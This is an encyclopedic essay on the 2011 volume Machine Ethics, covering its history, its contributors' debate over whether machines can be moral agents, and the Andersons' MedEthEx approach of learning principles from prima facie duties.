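# Machine Ethics (2011), edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson

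## Where the book came from and what it contains

*Machine Ethics*, published by Cambridge University Press in 2011, collects 31 essays by philosophers and computer scientists on whether a machine could make its own ethical decisions and how people might build one that does. Its editors are Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who specializes in applied ethics. When the contributors were writing, a robot vacuum cleaner was still a good example of an autonomous machine, and many of their cases are similarly modest, such as cash machines, driverless trains, and a robot that reminds an old woman to take her pills.

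### Ethics for machines

In the general introduction to *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish their subject from an older one, the ethics of people who use machines. In the older subject, the machine is a tool, and the person is responsible for using it properly. They define machine ethics as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding a way to resolve the dilemmas they meet, so that the machines behave responsibly through their own decisions.

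Machine ethics is needed because some machines act on their own. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner, while a Roomba moves around the room by itself. People would like machines to take over many jobs that are dangerous, unpleasant or short of workers, but nobody can supervise a machine's every move without losing the benefit of having it. The safeguards therefore have to be in the machine. This is fairly easy for a cash dispenser, because its designers can foresee everything it might do. They can make it hard for the money to reach the wrong person, limit the damage if it does, and protect the customer's privacy. It is harder for a robot that looks after the elderly, because the robot will run into situations that nobody foresaw.

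The Andersons' main example is a demonstration video of such a robot, a simple mobile machine that mostly sets and gives reminders. It asks the woman it cares for whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and lectures her on how important the pills are, which is paternalistic towards a competent adult. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing suggests that the woman knows. The robot promises to tell her when her favourite show and "the game" are on, though it is unclear whether it could handle a conflict between that promise and a more important duty. When the show starts, she has company and sends the robot away. It replies that she doesn't love it anymore, which delights her guests, and slinks off. The Andersons object that the line invites a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship from something incapable of one.

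They conclude that concern about the ethics of autonomous systems is overdue, and the list of faults is striking for a machine with so few behaviours. It is less clear that the example supports their remedy. Better designers could fix most of the faults in the video by cutting the lecture, asking the woman to consent to the camera and writing a different joke, and only the promise requires anything like ethical judgement from the robot.

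### Moor's kinds of agent

The book's first chapter, by the philosopher James Moor, is about the difference between a machine with careful designers and a machine that works out for itself what is right. In Anderson and Anderson's summary, Moor considers any computer a normative agent in a thin sense, because we can judge how well it does its job, whether that is proving theorems or keeping an aeroplane on course. He then distinguishes several ways in which ethics might be involved.

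An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose work has good or bad effects on people. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that ride camels in races in Qatar. They replaced young boys and so freed them from slavery, but nobody put any ethics into the robots. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose design constrains it to behave well, although it doesn't represent any ethical principle. Examples are automatic pilots and cash machines designed not to cheat the bank or the customer. Moor regards building in such constraints as good software engineering.

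An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to calculate what to do. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the board, identifies the legal moves, and rates each by how far it helps towards checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent its situation, identify the actions open to it, and rate them by some ethical theory. The analogy shows how such an agent would work but understates the difficulty of building one, because chess players agree on what counts as winning. Moor acknowledges that people have a limited understanding of ethics and of how learning takes place, and that computers lack the common sense and knowledge of the world that ethical decisions need.

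A full ethical agent has the consciousness, intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something) and free will we usually attribute to humans. Moor wonders whether "as if" versions of these would be enough. Several contributors deny that they would, and the dispute over moral agency takes up much of Part III.

The editors want to build explicit agents. In her chapter on "machine metaethics", Susan Anderson calls such a machine the ultimate goal of the field. She says it must be able to justify what it does, in understandable language, by citing a principle that people find intuitively acceptable. Otherwise, she thinks, the people who deal with it will not accept it as ethical. A neural network that had learned from examples to behave impeccably, but could cite no principle, would not meet this standard, although other researchers would still count it as an ethical machine.

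Susan Leigh Anderson qualifies the goal in two ways. She would begin with programs that advise human beings, partly because a machine that acts on moral principles has to know whether it has moral standing itself, a question that doesn't arise for an adviser. She would also keep autonomous machines out of any domain where the correct behaviour is controversial. Taken literally, this second restriction is severe, since few domains lack hard cases. It also relies on the editors' belief that ethicists agree about a great many particular dilemmas. Bruce McLaren, Helen Seville and Debora Field do not share the goal, and are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

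### Why bother

Moor gives three reasons for working on explicit agents: ethics is important in itself; machines are gaining autonomy, which will eventually force designers to make the governing principles explicit; and trying to program ethics should teach us something about it.

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), reprinted as the book's fourth chapter, makes the fullest case. It starts with driverless trains, which were by then common at airports and spreading to the London, Paris and Copenhagen metros. It asks whether we would want the system to take into account that a runaway train might have five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. An engineer could address this example by fencing off the tracks.

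Colin Allen and his co-authors also make an argument from complexity, which is harder to answer. Hundreds of engineers at different companies build the parts of a modern system, and perhaps none of them can predict how the whole will respond to something new. If so, making engineers aware of the values they build in is not enough, because the behaviour that matters is behaviour they did not predict. A complex automaton that unknowingly does harm is as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the people it hurts. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card, and when he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the company's computer flagged his account because the purchase looked suspicious. He fixed the problem with a phone call, but he and his co-authors ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving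 operation.

Allen and colleagues want engineers only to build machines that act as if they were moral agents. The machines need no free will, as Anderson and Anderson (2011) point out in their *Introduction* to Part II. Allen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind, but they think the engineering can go ahead regardless. They also expect it to help industry by opening up uses for autonomous machines that would otherwise look too risky.

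### From a workshop paper to a book

Michael Anderson recalls that when he and Susan Anderson conceived the project, at the turn of the century, the prevailing view was that it was science fiction. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), he says they set out to show that a system need not be fully realised to behave in ways that are of ethical concern, that ethics can be represented and computed, and that ethical principles can guide an autonomous system. Their first paper on the subject, "Towards Machine Ethics", written with Chris Armen, appeared at a workshop on agent organisations in San Jose in 2004.

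The three of them then chaired a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. It was one of eight symposia held that weekend by AAAI, the main American scientific society for artificial intelligence. AAAI (2005) published the proceedings, which contain nineteen papers and a preface, as technical report FS-05-06. The organisers had rejected a paper by Bill Hibbard, who complained in a *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that they had neglected reinforcement learning.

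The author note to Anderson and Anderson's *Robot be good*, a 2010 *Scientific American* article, describes the 2005 meeting as the first international symposium on machine ethics. That is fair if only meetings held under the name "machine ethics" count. Iva Smit had chaired a workshop in Baden-Baden in 2002 on decision making, including ethical decisions, in humans and in artificial intelligence. Its participants over the next few years included Allen, Wallach and the Andersons. Gianmarco Veruggio held a symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo in 2004.

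A special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in the summer of 2006. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) described the field as concerned with how machines behave toward human users and other machines, and said its aim was a machine guided by an acceptable ethical principle. By 2011 they were defining the field by that aim. The change matters a little, because an honest cash machine would fit the 2006 description but not the 2011 definition.

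The issue was close to a first draft of the book. Researchr, a bibliographic site, lists eight articles on machine ethics in it. Five became chapters under the same titles: those by Moor, by Allen and colleagues, by McLaren, by Thomas Powers and by Christopher Grau. Marcello Guarini, Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Anderson, who were lead authors on the other three, wrote or co-wrote chapters under new titles.

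Most of these lines go back to the symposium. Moor's paper there was on the nature and importance of machine ethics, and he added "difficulty" to the title in 2006. Grau kept his pun, "There is no 'I' in 'robot'", in all three versions. Powers's "Deontological Machine Ethics" became "Prospects for a Kantian Machine", and Guarini's paper on particularism, the view that moral judgement can do without general principles, has a successor in chapter 18. Susan Anderson's "Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics' and Machine Metaethics" (2005) seems to have led to two chapters, one on metaethics and one against Asimov's laws. Bringsjord's group moved from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to category theory, a much more abstract branch of mathematics. Steve Torrance wrote on machine ethics for both the symposium and the book, and a symposium paper on the legal status of a nonbiological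 machine anticipates David Calverley's chapter on legal rights.

Some symposium papers have no corresponding chapter in the book, including those on the Utilibot project, a plan for a mobile robot that would run on utilitarian principles, and on a proposal to use statistics about common sense as a safety valve. Wallach, Allen and Smit's symposium paper on top-down and bottom-up designs came out instead in *Ethics and artificial agents*, a 2008 special issue of the journal *AI & Society*.

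Other chapters are older than the symposium. James Gips presented the first version of chapter 14 at a workshop in Perdido Key, Florida, in May 1991, according to the title page of his *Towards the Ethical Robot*. Roger Clarke's study of Asimov's laws first appeared in two parts in the magazine *Computer*, in 1993 and 1994. J. Storrs Hall put "Ethics for Machines" on the web in 2000. Luciano Floridi's "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" has the same title as an article he and J. W. Sanders published in 2004. With the five from the special issue and a 2007 paper by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, at least ten of the 31 chapters have titles that had already been published. The editors present the essays as first steps, but some were up to twenty years old, so anyone who cites a chapter as the state of the field in 2011 should check when it was written.

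### The five parts

The contents list of Anderson and Anderson divides up as follows.

| Part | Chapters | Main contributors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. The nature of machine ethics | 1–3 | Moor, S. L. Anderson, Hall | What would an ethical machine be? |
| II. The importance of machine ethics | 4–5 | Allen, Wallach and Smit; Sherry Turkle | Why does it matter now? |
| III. Issues concerning machine ethics | 6–13 | Drew McDermott, Torrance, Blay Whitby, John Sullins, S. L. Anderson, Deborah Johnson, Floridi, Calverley | Can a machine be a moral agent, or have rights? |
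| IV. Approaches to machine ethics | 14–27 | Gips, Clarke, McLaren, Guarini, Bringsjord and colleagues, Peter Danielson, Grau, Powers, the Andersons | Which ethics should go into a machine, and by what technique? |
| V. Visions for machine ethics | 28–31 | Seville and Field, Hall, S. L. Anderson, Eric Dietrich | What could such machines do for ethics, and for us? |

Part IV, on methods, has fourteen chapters, nearly half the book. It opens with Gips's survey, which Anderson and Anderson (2011) call seminal in their *Introduction* to Part IV. Two chapters on Asimov's laws follow, then six on techniques from artificial intelligence, two on psychological and sociological approaches, and three that start from philosophical theories. The last of these three presents the editors' own method, which grew out of earlier work that included MedEthEx, their program for advice on medical ethics.

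The final part is generally more speculative. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to Part V, report that Seville and Field propose a web assistant that would point out the consequences of a choice, or even let the user experience them in virtual reality. Seville and Field would leave personal dilemmas to each person's own values. On social policy, they think a machine could in principle do better than people, because it could check for consistency and represent everyone affected.

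The selection is broad, but the editors give their own position the most space and often the final say. Susan Anderson wrote or co-wrote five of the 31 chapters, and her work appears in every part except Part II. The editors also argue in their introductions. In the *Introduction* to Part III, Anderson and Anderson (2011) describe McDermott's doubts about ethical machines, then immediately warn that critics will reject his definition of an ethical dilemma and refer readers to Susan Anderson's chapter.

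### Was it the first?

According to the biographical note that the bookseller Fishpond prints with the book, Michael Anderson, together with Susan Anderson, established machine ethics as a bona fide field of scientific inquiry. That is reasonable if it refers to their symposium and special issue, but the book had several predecessors.

Hall's *Beyond AI* came out in 2007, and Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in 2009. Michael Anissimov, on the website Accelerating Future, described *Moral Machines* as the first published book exclusively on "Friendly AI", a related term for much the same concern. Hall objected in a post for the Foresight Institute, *First machine ethics book*, that his own book had come out a couple of years earlier and had grown out of his 2000 essay. Whether Hall's book was first depends on how one defines the subject, since Danielson had published *Artificial Morality*,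 on virtuous robots for virtual games, in 1992.

The Andersons' volume was at best the fourth book in the area, but it brought together a wider range of views. *Beyond AI* and *Artificial Morality* each give one author's view. *Moral Machines* gives the view of two, who surveyed other people's systems and concluded that working down from an ethical theory is computationally unworkable for real-time decisions. All four of these authors have chapters in the Andersons' collection. People who had built or proposed such systems also make their own case there, alongside philosophers who think the whole project is based on a mistake.

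## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

In the *General Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson present Part III as raising issues that the field has to resolve if it is to progress. The main one is whether a machine could be a moral agent, that is, a being whose actions we can judge right or wrong as its own. We can judge that a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug acted wrongly, but nobody thinks this of an earthquake that kills people. Some contributors think a robot nurse is more like the earthquake, others think it is more like the human nurse, and one puts it in a category of its own.

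### The case against

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks existing work in machine ethics has little bearing on what would make a machine itself ethical or unethical. In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), he sorts this work into topics such as simulations of altruism, programs that provably avoid some unethical act, and programs that reason with an ethical theory. He says ethical behaviour would require "solving all of AI", and even that might not be enough.

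In Anderson and Anderson's summary, McDermott's objection is that a machine can't be tempted. His standard case of an ethical dilemma is someone who knows what is right but whose own interest, or the interest of someone they care about, pulls the other way. He attributes this pull, and the regret that follows, to peculiarities of the human brain that are virtually impossible to automate. A machine without them can neither give in to temptation nor resist it. He is partly right. A program that works out the most ethical action may run on exactly the same code as one that works out the cheapest flight, with different labels on the numbers, and the answer matters to neither program.

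Susan Anderson replies that few ethicists would accept this definition. They usually call a situation a dilemma when several actions are possible and it is unclear which is right. Someone who knows which action is right but doesn't want to do it has a different problem, weakness of will, and Anderson sees no reason to reproduce that in a machine.

According to Anderson and Anderson, Steve Torrance objected in his 2005 symposium paper that a full ethical agent has to be organic. He held that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that only sentient beings can be subjects of moral concern or moral appraisal. If both premises are true, a silicon robot cannot do wrong or be wronged.

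Torrance does not oppose building such machines. In *Machine Ethics and the Idea of a More-Than-Human Moral World* (2011), he separates practical machine ethics, which includes care robots and advisers for clinicians, from the philosophical question of whether artificial agents can have moral status. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), he distinguishes moral producers, who act well or badly, from moral consumers, who are affected by those actions, and asks whether a robot would need a mind to be either.

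The premise about organic beings is the weaker one. Moor answers that nobody can be sure future machines will lack the qualities we now think of as uniquely human, and J. Storrs Hall adds that we can't be certain any other person is conscious. These replies leave the question open but don't show that a machine could feel. The premise also excludes less than it appears to, because Torrance (2014) regards highly bio-engineered artificial agents as strong candidates for consciousness.

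In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz gives a more recent defence of the premise that agency needs sentience. She argues that algorithms are in effect moral versions of the philosopher's zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no inner experience. In her view they can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack sentience and with it the understanding that morality requires. This will persuade anyone who thinks you have to know what pain is like to grasp why hurting people is wrong. Susan Anderson rejects that assumption. She thinks a machine could take suffering into account without feeling any, and points out that emotions often lead people to behave badly.

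Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics, rejects both extremes. Her chapter, *Computer Systems* (2011), has the same title and thesis as her earlier journal article. *Computer systems* (2006) lists five conditions that action theory sets for an action: the agent has internal mental states, including an "intending to act"; the agent's body moves; the internal states cause the movement; the movement has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it. Johnson thinks a computer can meet every condition except the one about mental states. For example, its internal states can cause it to change pixels or switch off a life-support machine.

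Johnson thinks a computer can never intend to act. In her example, two men, John and Jack, have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something, and both have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intention, and Johnson attributes that difference to human freedom. Some computers may be non-deterministic, but she says we can't know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that people are.

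Johnson nevertheless argues that computers are not morally neutral. A landmine can explode under a child years after a battle, when no person intervenes. It differs from a falling rock because its designer built it to explode under pressure and soldiers put it in that field. Johnson concludes that designer, artifact and user act together, and that all three deserve moral scrutiny. She then considers a program that breaks into computers and learns better techniques until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly what it does. She thinks their ignorance doesn't change her conclusion, because releasing something they didn't fully understand was risky behaviour.

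Johnson's conclusion that a computer can never be a moral agent goes further than her argument supports. If we can't know whether a computer's non-determinism resembles human freedom, we should say that we don't know whether it could be an agent. She also calls human freedom "somewhat mysterious", which makes it an awkward standard for excluding anything. Her point about designers and users is much stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory of freedom, and someone who believed that machines were agents could accept it in full.

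### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Sanders defend a "mind-less morality", which sets aside the question of whether an agent has mental states. They require an agent to be interactive (it responds to its surroundings by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (experience can change the rules by which it changes state). They count such an agent as a moral agent if it can perform actions that cause good or evil.

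Floridi asks us to imagine watching a hospital through a security camera. Two figures, H and W, one human and one artificial, respond to patients, make their own decisions, and revise their procedures as treatments succeed or fail. H kills a patient and W cures her. He thinks that if we can't tell which figure is human, we have to call both moral agents.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a defeat, the operator removes the bead for each move played, which makes those moves less likely next time. After a draw or a win, the operator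 adds more beads of the same colour. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, but someone who watches a whole tournament sees a player that adapts, and so an agent. Someone who also looks inside the boxes sees beads being added and removed by a fixed rule, and so does not see an agent.

Floridi separates accountability from responsibility to answer the objection that nobody can blame software. He agrees that scolding a phone app would be ridiculous. An agent is accountable for a good or evil if it is the source of it, but is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving lives, although for the dog it is a game. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father, but he is not to blame because he was trying not to. People can likewise deal with a harmful program without blaming it, by modifying, isolating or deleting it.

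This vocabulary is useful, but Menace raises a problem. If looking inside the boxes turns an agent into a non-agent, then a company could make its software a moral agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi more or less accepts this, since he links agency to software whose code users cannot inspect. His critics focus on what the choice of level leaves out. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, think it is dangerous to adopt a level that hides the people behind a system. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and concludes that designers remain strongly responsible even for an agent that rewrites its own program.

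John Sullins builds on Floridi's approach but asks for more. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, says that a robot has to meet three conditions, viewed from a reasonable level of abstraction:

- It is autonomous in the engineer's sense, so no person or other machine directly controls it. This excludes the remotely operated Predator drone.
- Its behaviour is complex enough that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The intention need not be real in any strict philosophical sense.
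- We can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has a responsibility to someone else, such as a duty to care for a patient.

Sullins compares robots to guide dogs, which people breed and train for a purpose. We praise both the trainer and the dog, so something people have made can apparently share the credit. His strongest argument is a reply to Selmer Bringsjord, who programmed a robot called PERI to either hold a globe or drop it, with dropping it representing a wrong action. Bringsjord argued that PERI is not a moral agent because it only follows its program or a random number. Sullins answers that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program people too, so if free will means escaping all such influences, perhaps nobody has it.

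Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think the comparison with upbringing fails. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, they argue that a robot's history as a product of engineering would undermine its autonomy even if it had every capacity we usually expect of a moral agent. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* objects more bluntly to Sullins that it is not even easy to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. It is also unclear how much Sullins is claiming. He says that a robot caregiver meeting all three conditions "would be quite a machine" and that nobody yet offers one, but he also says that the modest robots of his own day are moral agents "of a sort".

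### A refused dose

Susan Anderson tries to avoid the dispute over whether machines can have consciousness or free will. In *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (2011), she argues that a machine might need such things before we could hold it responsible, but that it doesn't need them to do the right thing and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, which is all the editors require.

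Suppose a care robot offers an old man his heart tablet and he refuses it. The robot can tell the nurse against his wishes, or respect his decision and risk his health. It stays silent, and by evening he is in hospital because he missed an important tablet. Any competent ethicist would have told the robot to report the refusal.

We can say that the robot made the wrong decision without knowing anything about its inner life. We can also ask for its reasons. If it answered that a competent adult may refuse treatment, its engineers would know to check whether it gave too little weight to serious harm or had wrong information about the tablet. Susan Anderson's reply works well for these purposes, but it is less help when the man's daughter wants to know who is to blame. If the robot can't be responsible, then either somebody else is or nobody is, and the reply doesn't settle which. Johnson would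 look at the people who designed the robot and the people who put it in the man's flat.

The case also supports her reply to McDermott. The robot faced a hard choice between two duties, which most ethicists would call a dilemma, and it chose wrongly without being tempted. Giving it selfish impulses to resist would not have helped the patient. But if a human nurse had known about the refusal and kept quiet because reporting it would have made her late home, we would think worse of her than of the robot or of a colleague who had misjudged the risk. McDermott is trying to explain that difference, which remains however we define a dilemma.

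### Machines that advise and machines that act

Blay Whitby's chapter, "On Computable Morality", separates the question of whether machines can make ethical decisions from whether they should. He says that machines that give moral advice, and even make moral decisions, are already coming into use, and asks whether society should control or ban the research. He suspects that the choice of technique matters, since conventional rule-based systems may be more predictable than more ambitious kinds of AI.

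McLaren, Seville and Field would limit machines to giving advice, so that a person makes the decision and remains answerable for it. The editors see advisers as only a stage on the way to machines that act. Whitby's subtitle describes his chapter as an examination of machines as moral advisors, and his doubts extend to these machines too. An adviser leaves the human in charge only if the human is willing to disagree with it, and a tired nurse with forty patients may not be.

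The case of the refused dose shows a different limit. If a robot asks the nurse whether it should report a patient's refusal, it has already reported it. It could advise the patient instead, but he has made up his mind. For some duties, particularly confidentiality, the robot can't ask another person to decide without making the decision itself. A designer could program the robot to report every refusal, which is predictable and perhaps the best policy, but the designer would then be deciding in advance that reporting always takes priority over the patient's privacy.

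The argument has continued since the book. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer a paper by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who found none of the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents convincing. Formosa and Ryan think it is a mistake to judge all such agents together, and that people should ask which sort of agent, in which setting, and for what purpose. They answer the complaint that ethicists disagree by pointing to broad agreement in some areas where people have already built such systems, such as the rules of war and medical ethics. Their reply is close to Susan Anderson's restriction to uncontroversial domains. That restriction would let the care robot act where professional guidance is clear, but the robot would have to recognise when it isn't.

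### Andrew and the Three Laws

Moral standing concerns what people may do to machines. A being can have it without being a moral agent, as most people believe babies do. Susan Anderson examines the moral standing of machines through Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" and his Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

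Andrew, the robot in the story, is a gifted woodcarver who earns money and persuades a court to grant him his freedom, but the laws of robotics still bind him. Two young men meet him on his way to a library, order him to take off his clothes, and talk about ordering him to take himself apart. He would have to obey, because obedience ranks above self-protection, and he can't fight them off because he might hurt them.

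Anderson reviews the characteristics that philosophers have proposed as the basis of moral standing, including sentience, self-consciousness and the capacity for moral agency. Andrew meets them well enough that it seems wrong to make him a slave. It would be much harder to tell whether a real robot had moral standing, so she adds an argument that doesn't depend on it. Kant believed that animals have no moral standing but that we still shouldn't be cruel to them, because people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. She thinks the same applies to robots that resemble us. The Three Laws leave a robot open to abuse, so they are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not the robot has moral standing.

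The argument from Kant is clever, but it is too narrow to support her whole conclusion. It rests on a claim about human psychology that might be false, and it doesn't apply to a welding arm that doesn't resemble a person. It also seems to count more against the young men than against the laws. A rule forbidding people to give degrading orders would meet the objection without changing Asimov's laws. Her argument from Andrew's own moral standing is more damaging, because no rule for bystanders would make it acceptable to build a person who must obey everyone.

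Formosa and Ryan address the same worry about slavery. They see no problem with using a robot vacuum cleaner, because it has no advanced moral capacities. A conscious machine with free will would deserve rights like ours, but they think this is a reason to treat it well, not a reason to avoid building it, just as people can have children even though enslaving them would be wrong. Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, complains that writers on healthcare robots have mostly discussed protecting patients and neglected how people should treat the robots.

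David Calverley's chapter is about legal rights. The law already distinguishes between a human being and a legal person. A company can own property, make contracts and appear in court, though it has no feelings. Calverley therefore sees no barrier in principle to a machine becoming a legal person, if it showed enough autonomy and intentionality. Legal personhood would not settle either of the older disputes, since courts recognise companies without deciding whether they have minds. It could also do harm, because if the care robot were a legal person with no money, the daughter could win her case against it and collect nothing.

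### What evidence could settle

The dispute is partly about the word "agent". Johnson denies that computers are moral agents and Floridi says they are, but both think that a program's behaviour can be morally evaluated and that blaming the program would be absurd. They disagree about whether "agent" is a good name for a program, and about whether using it will lead people to forget the designers. No discovery about computers would settle the first question, but researchers could study the second by looking at how people talk and behave.

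The disagreement about inner states is more serious, and it is only partly factual. McDermott predicts that temptation is virtually impossible to automate, and engineers could in principle refute him by building a machine with conflicting motives and something like regret. Torrance's claim that only organic beings are sentient is also factual, although testing it would require an accepted theory of consciousness. But even if someone proved that no silicon machine can feel anything, Floridi would still call some of them moral agents and Véliz would still refuse, because they disagree about what moral agency requires.

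That leaves the question of who is responsible when a machine causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", the idea that the less people can control what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Johnson answers that people who release a machine they can't predict are responsible for taking that risk. An investigator could find out whether the makers of the care robot tested it on a refused dose, and whether they could have foreseen that it would stay silent. But if they had tested it thoroughly and could not have foreseen the silence, a court or a legislature would still have to decide whether they owe the old man compensation.

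## How to build ethics into a machine

A care robot that has to choose between a patient's health and his wishes needs a way to compare them. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited *Machine Ethics*, spent several years writing programs that could do this, and chapter 27 presents their method.

### From pleasure to duties

Their first program, JEREMY, applied Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, with everyone counting equally. For each person an action would affect, the user chose a level of pleasure, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers, added up the results for everyone, and recommended the action with the highest total (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006).

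Suppose someone could save five people by killing a sixth. If we count living as very pleasurable and dying as very displeasurable, and treat every outcome as very likely, each survivor adds 1.6 and each death subtracts 1.6. Killing scores 6.4 and refusing scores −6.4, so JEREMY would recommend killing the sixth person.

Most ethicists think Bentham's utilitarianism is the wrong answer. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (chapter 27), object that it considers only future consequences, and so ignores people's rights and what they deserve for their past behaviour. Christopher Grau's chapter also questions whether robots should be utilitarian just because that theory is the easiest to program. Some philosophers still prefer a single duty. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may eventually have only one, to "satisfice expected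 welfare", which roughly means aiming for a result that is good enough.

The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Each is a prima facie duty, which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross separated the duty to avoid harm from the duty to do good and made it the stronger of the two, so his theory can explain why we shouldn't kill one person to save five.

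Ross doesn't give a rule for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson imagine that you have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Ross would tell you to use your intuition, which is no help to a machine and lets people rationalise whatever suits them. The Andersons therefore wanted a machine to learn a decision principle, a rule for determining which action is preferable when duties conflict, from cases on which ethicists agree. The idea comes from John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people generalise from their judgements about particular cases, test the result on new cases, and revise it.

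### Four patients

MedEthEx advises on one dilemma in medical ethics. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either try again to change his mind or accept his decision. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, benefit the patient, and respect his autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands his situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1.

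Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases:

- **Case 1.** A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. His decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it.
- **Case 2.** A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. So little is at stake that the doctor should accept.
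- **Case 3.** A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again.
- **Case 4.** A man with a large growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. He is depressed and resigned to being an outcast. The doctor should try again.

The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. A positive score for harm means that the action prevents it.

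| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| 2 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3 | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The last column is the score of the right action minus the score of the wrong one. In case 1, that is −2 − 2 = −4 for harm, the same for benefit, and 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy.

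The Andersons say that giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, though simpler, can't capture how the duties are related, and two of their own cases prove it. If the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy are *h*, *b* and *a*, Case 1 requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*, and Case 3 requires 2*h* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*. Doubling the second inequality makes 4*h* + 4*b* greater than 4*a*, so 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. But the problem is partly due to the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +6 instead of +2, weights could fit all four cases.

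The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative ones. The positive examples are the differences in the table. The negative examples are the same differences with the signs reversed, because if accepting is better than trying again, then trying again isn't better than accepting. For case 1, the program can require an autonomy difference of at least 3. This covers case 1 and none of the negative examples, whose autonomy differences are −3, −2, 2 and 2. The program then looks for another clause to cover the next case.

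The result was four clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy any of these:

1. Autonomy is at least 3.
2. Harm is at least −1, benefit is at least −3, and autonomy is at least −1.
3. Harm is at least 1, and autonomy is at least −2.
4. Benefit is at least 3, and autonomy is at least −2.

Under this principle, the doctor should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow him to come to any harm or make him lose a large benefit. Otherwise the doctor should accept the decision. Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated the principle before, though it was implicit in ethicists' judgements.

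The scoring allows 18 different cases of the dilemma. In the 14 that the program had not seen, the rule agreed with the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and with the project's own ethicist. These ethicists had also supplied the answers in the training cases.

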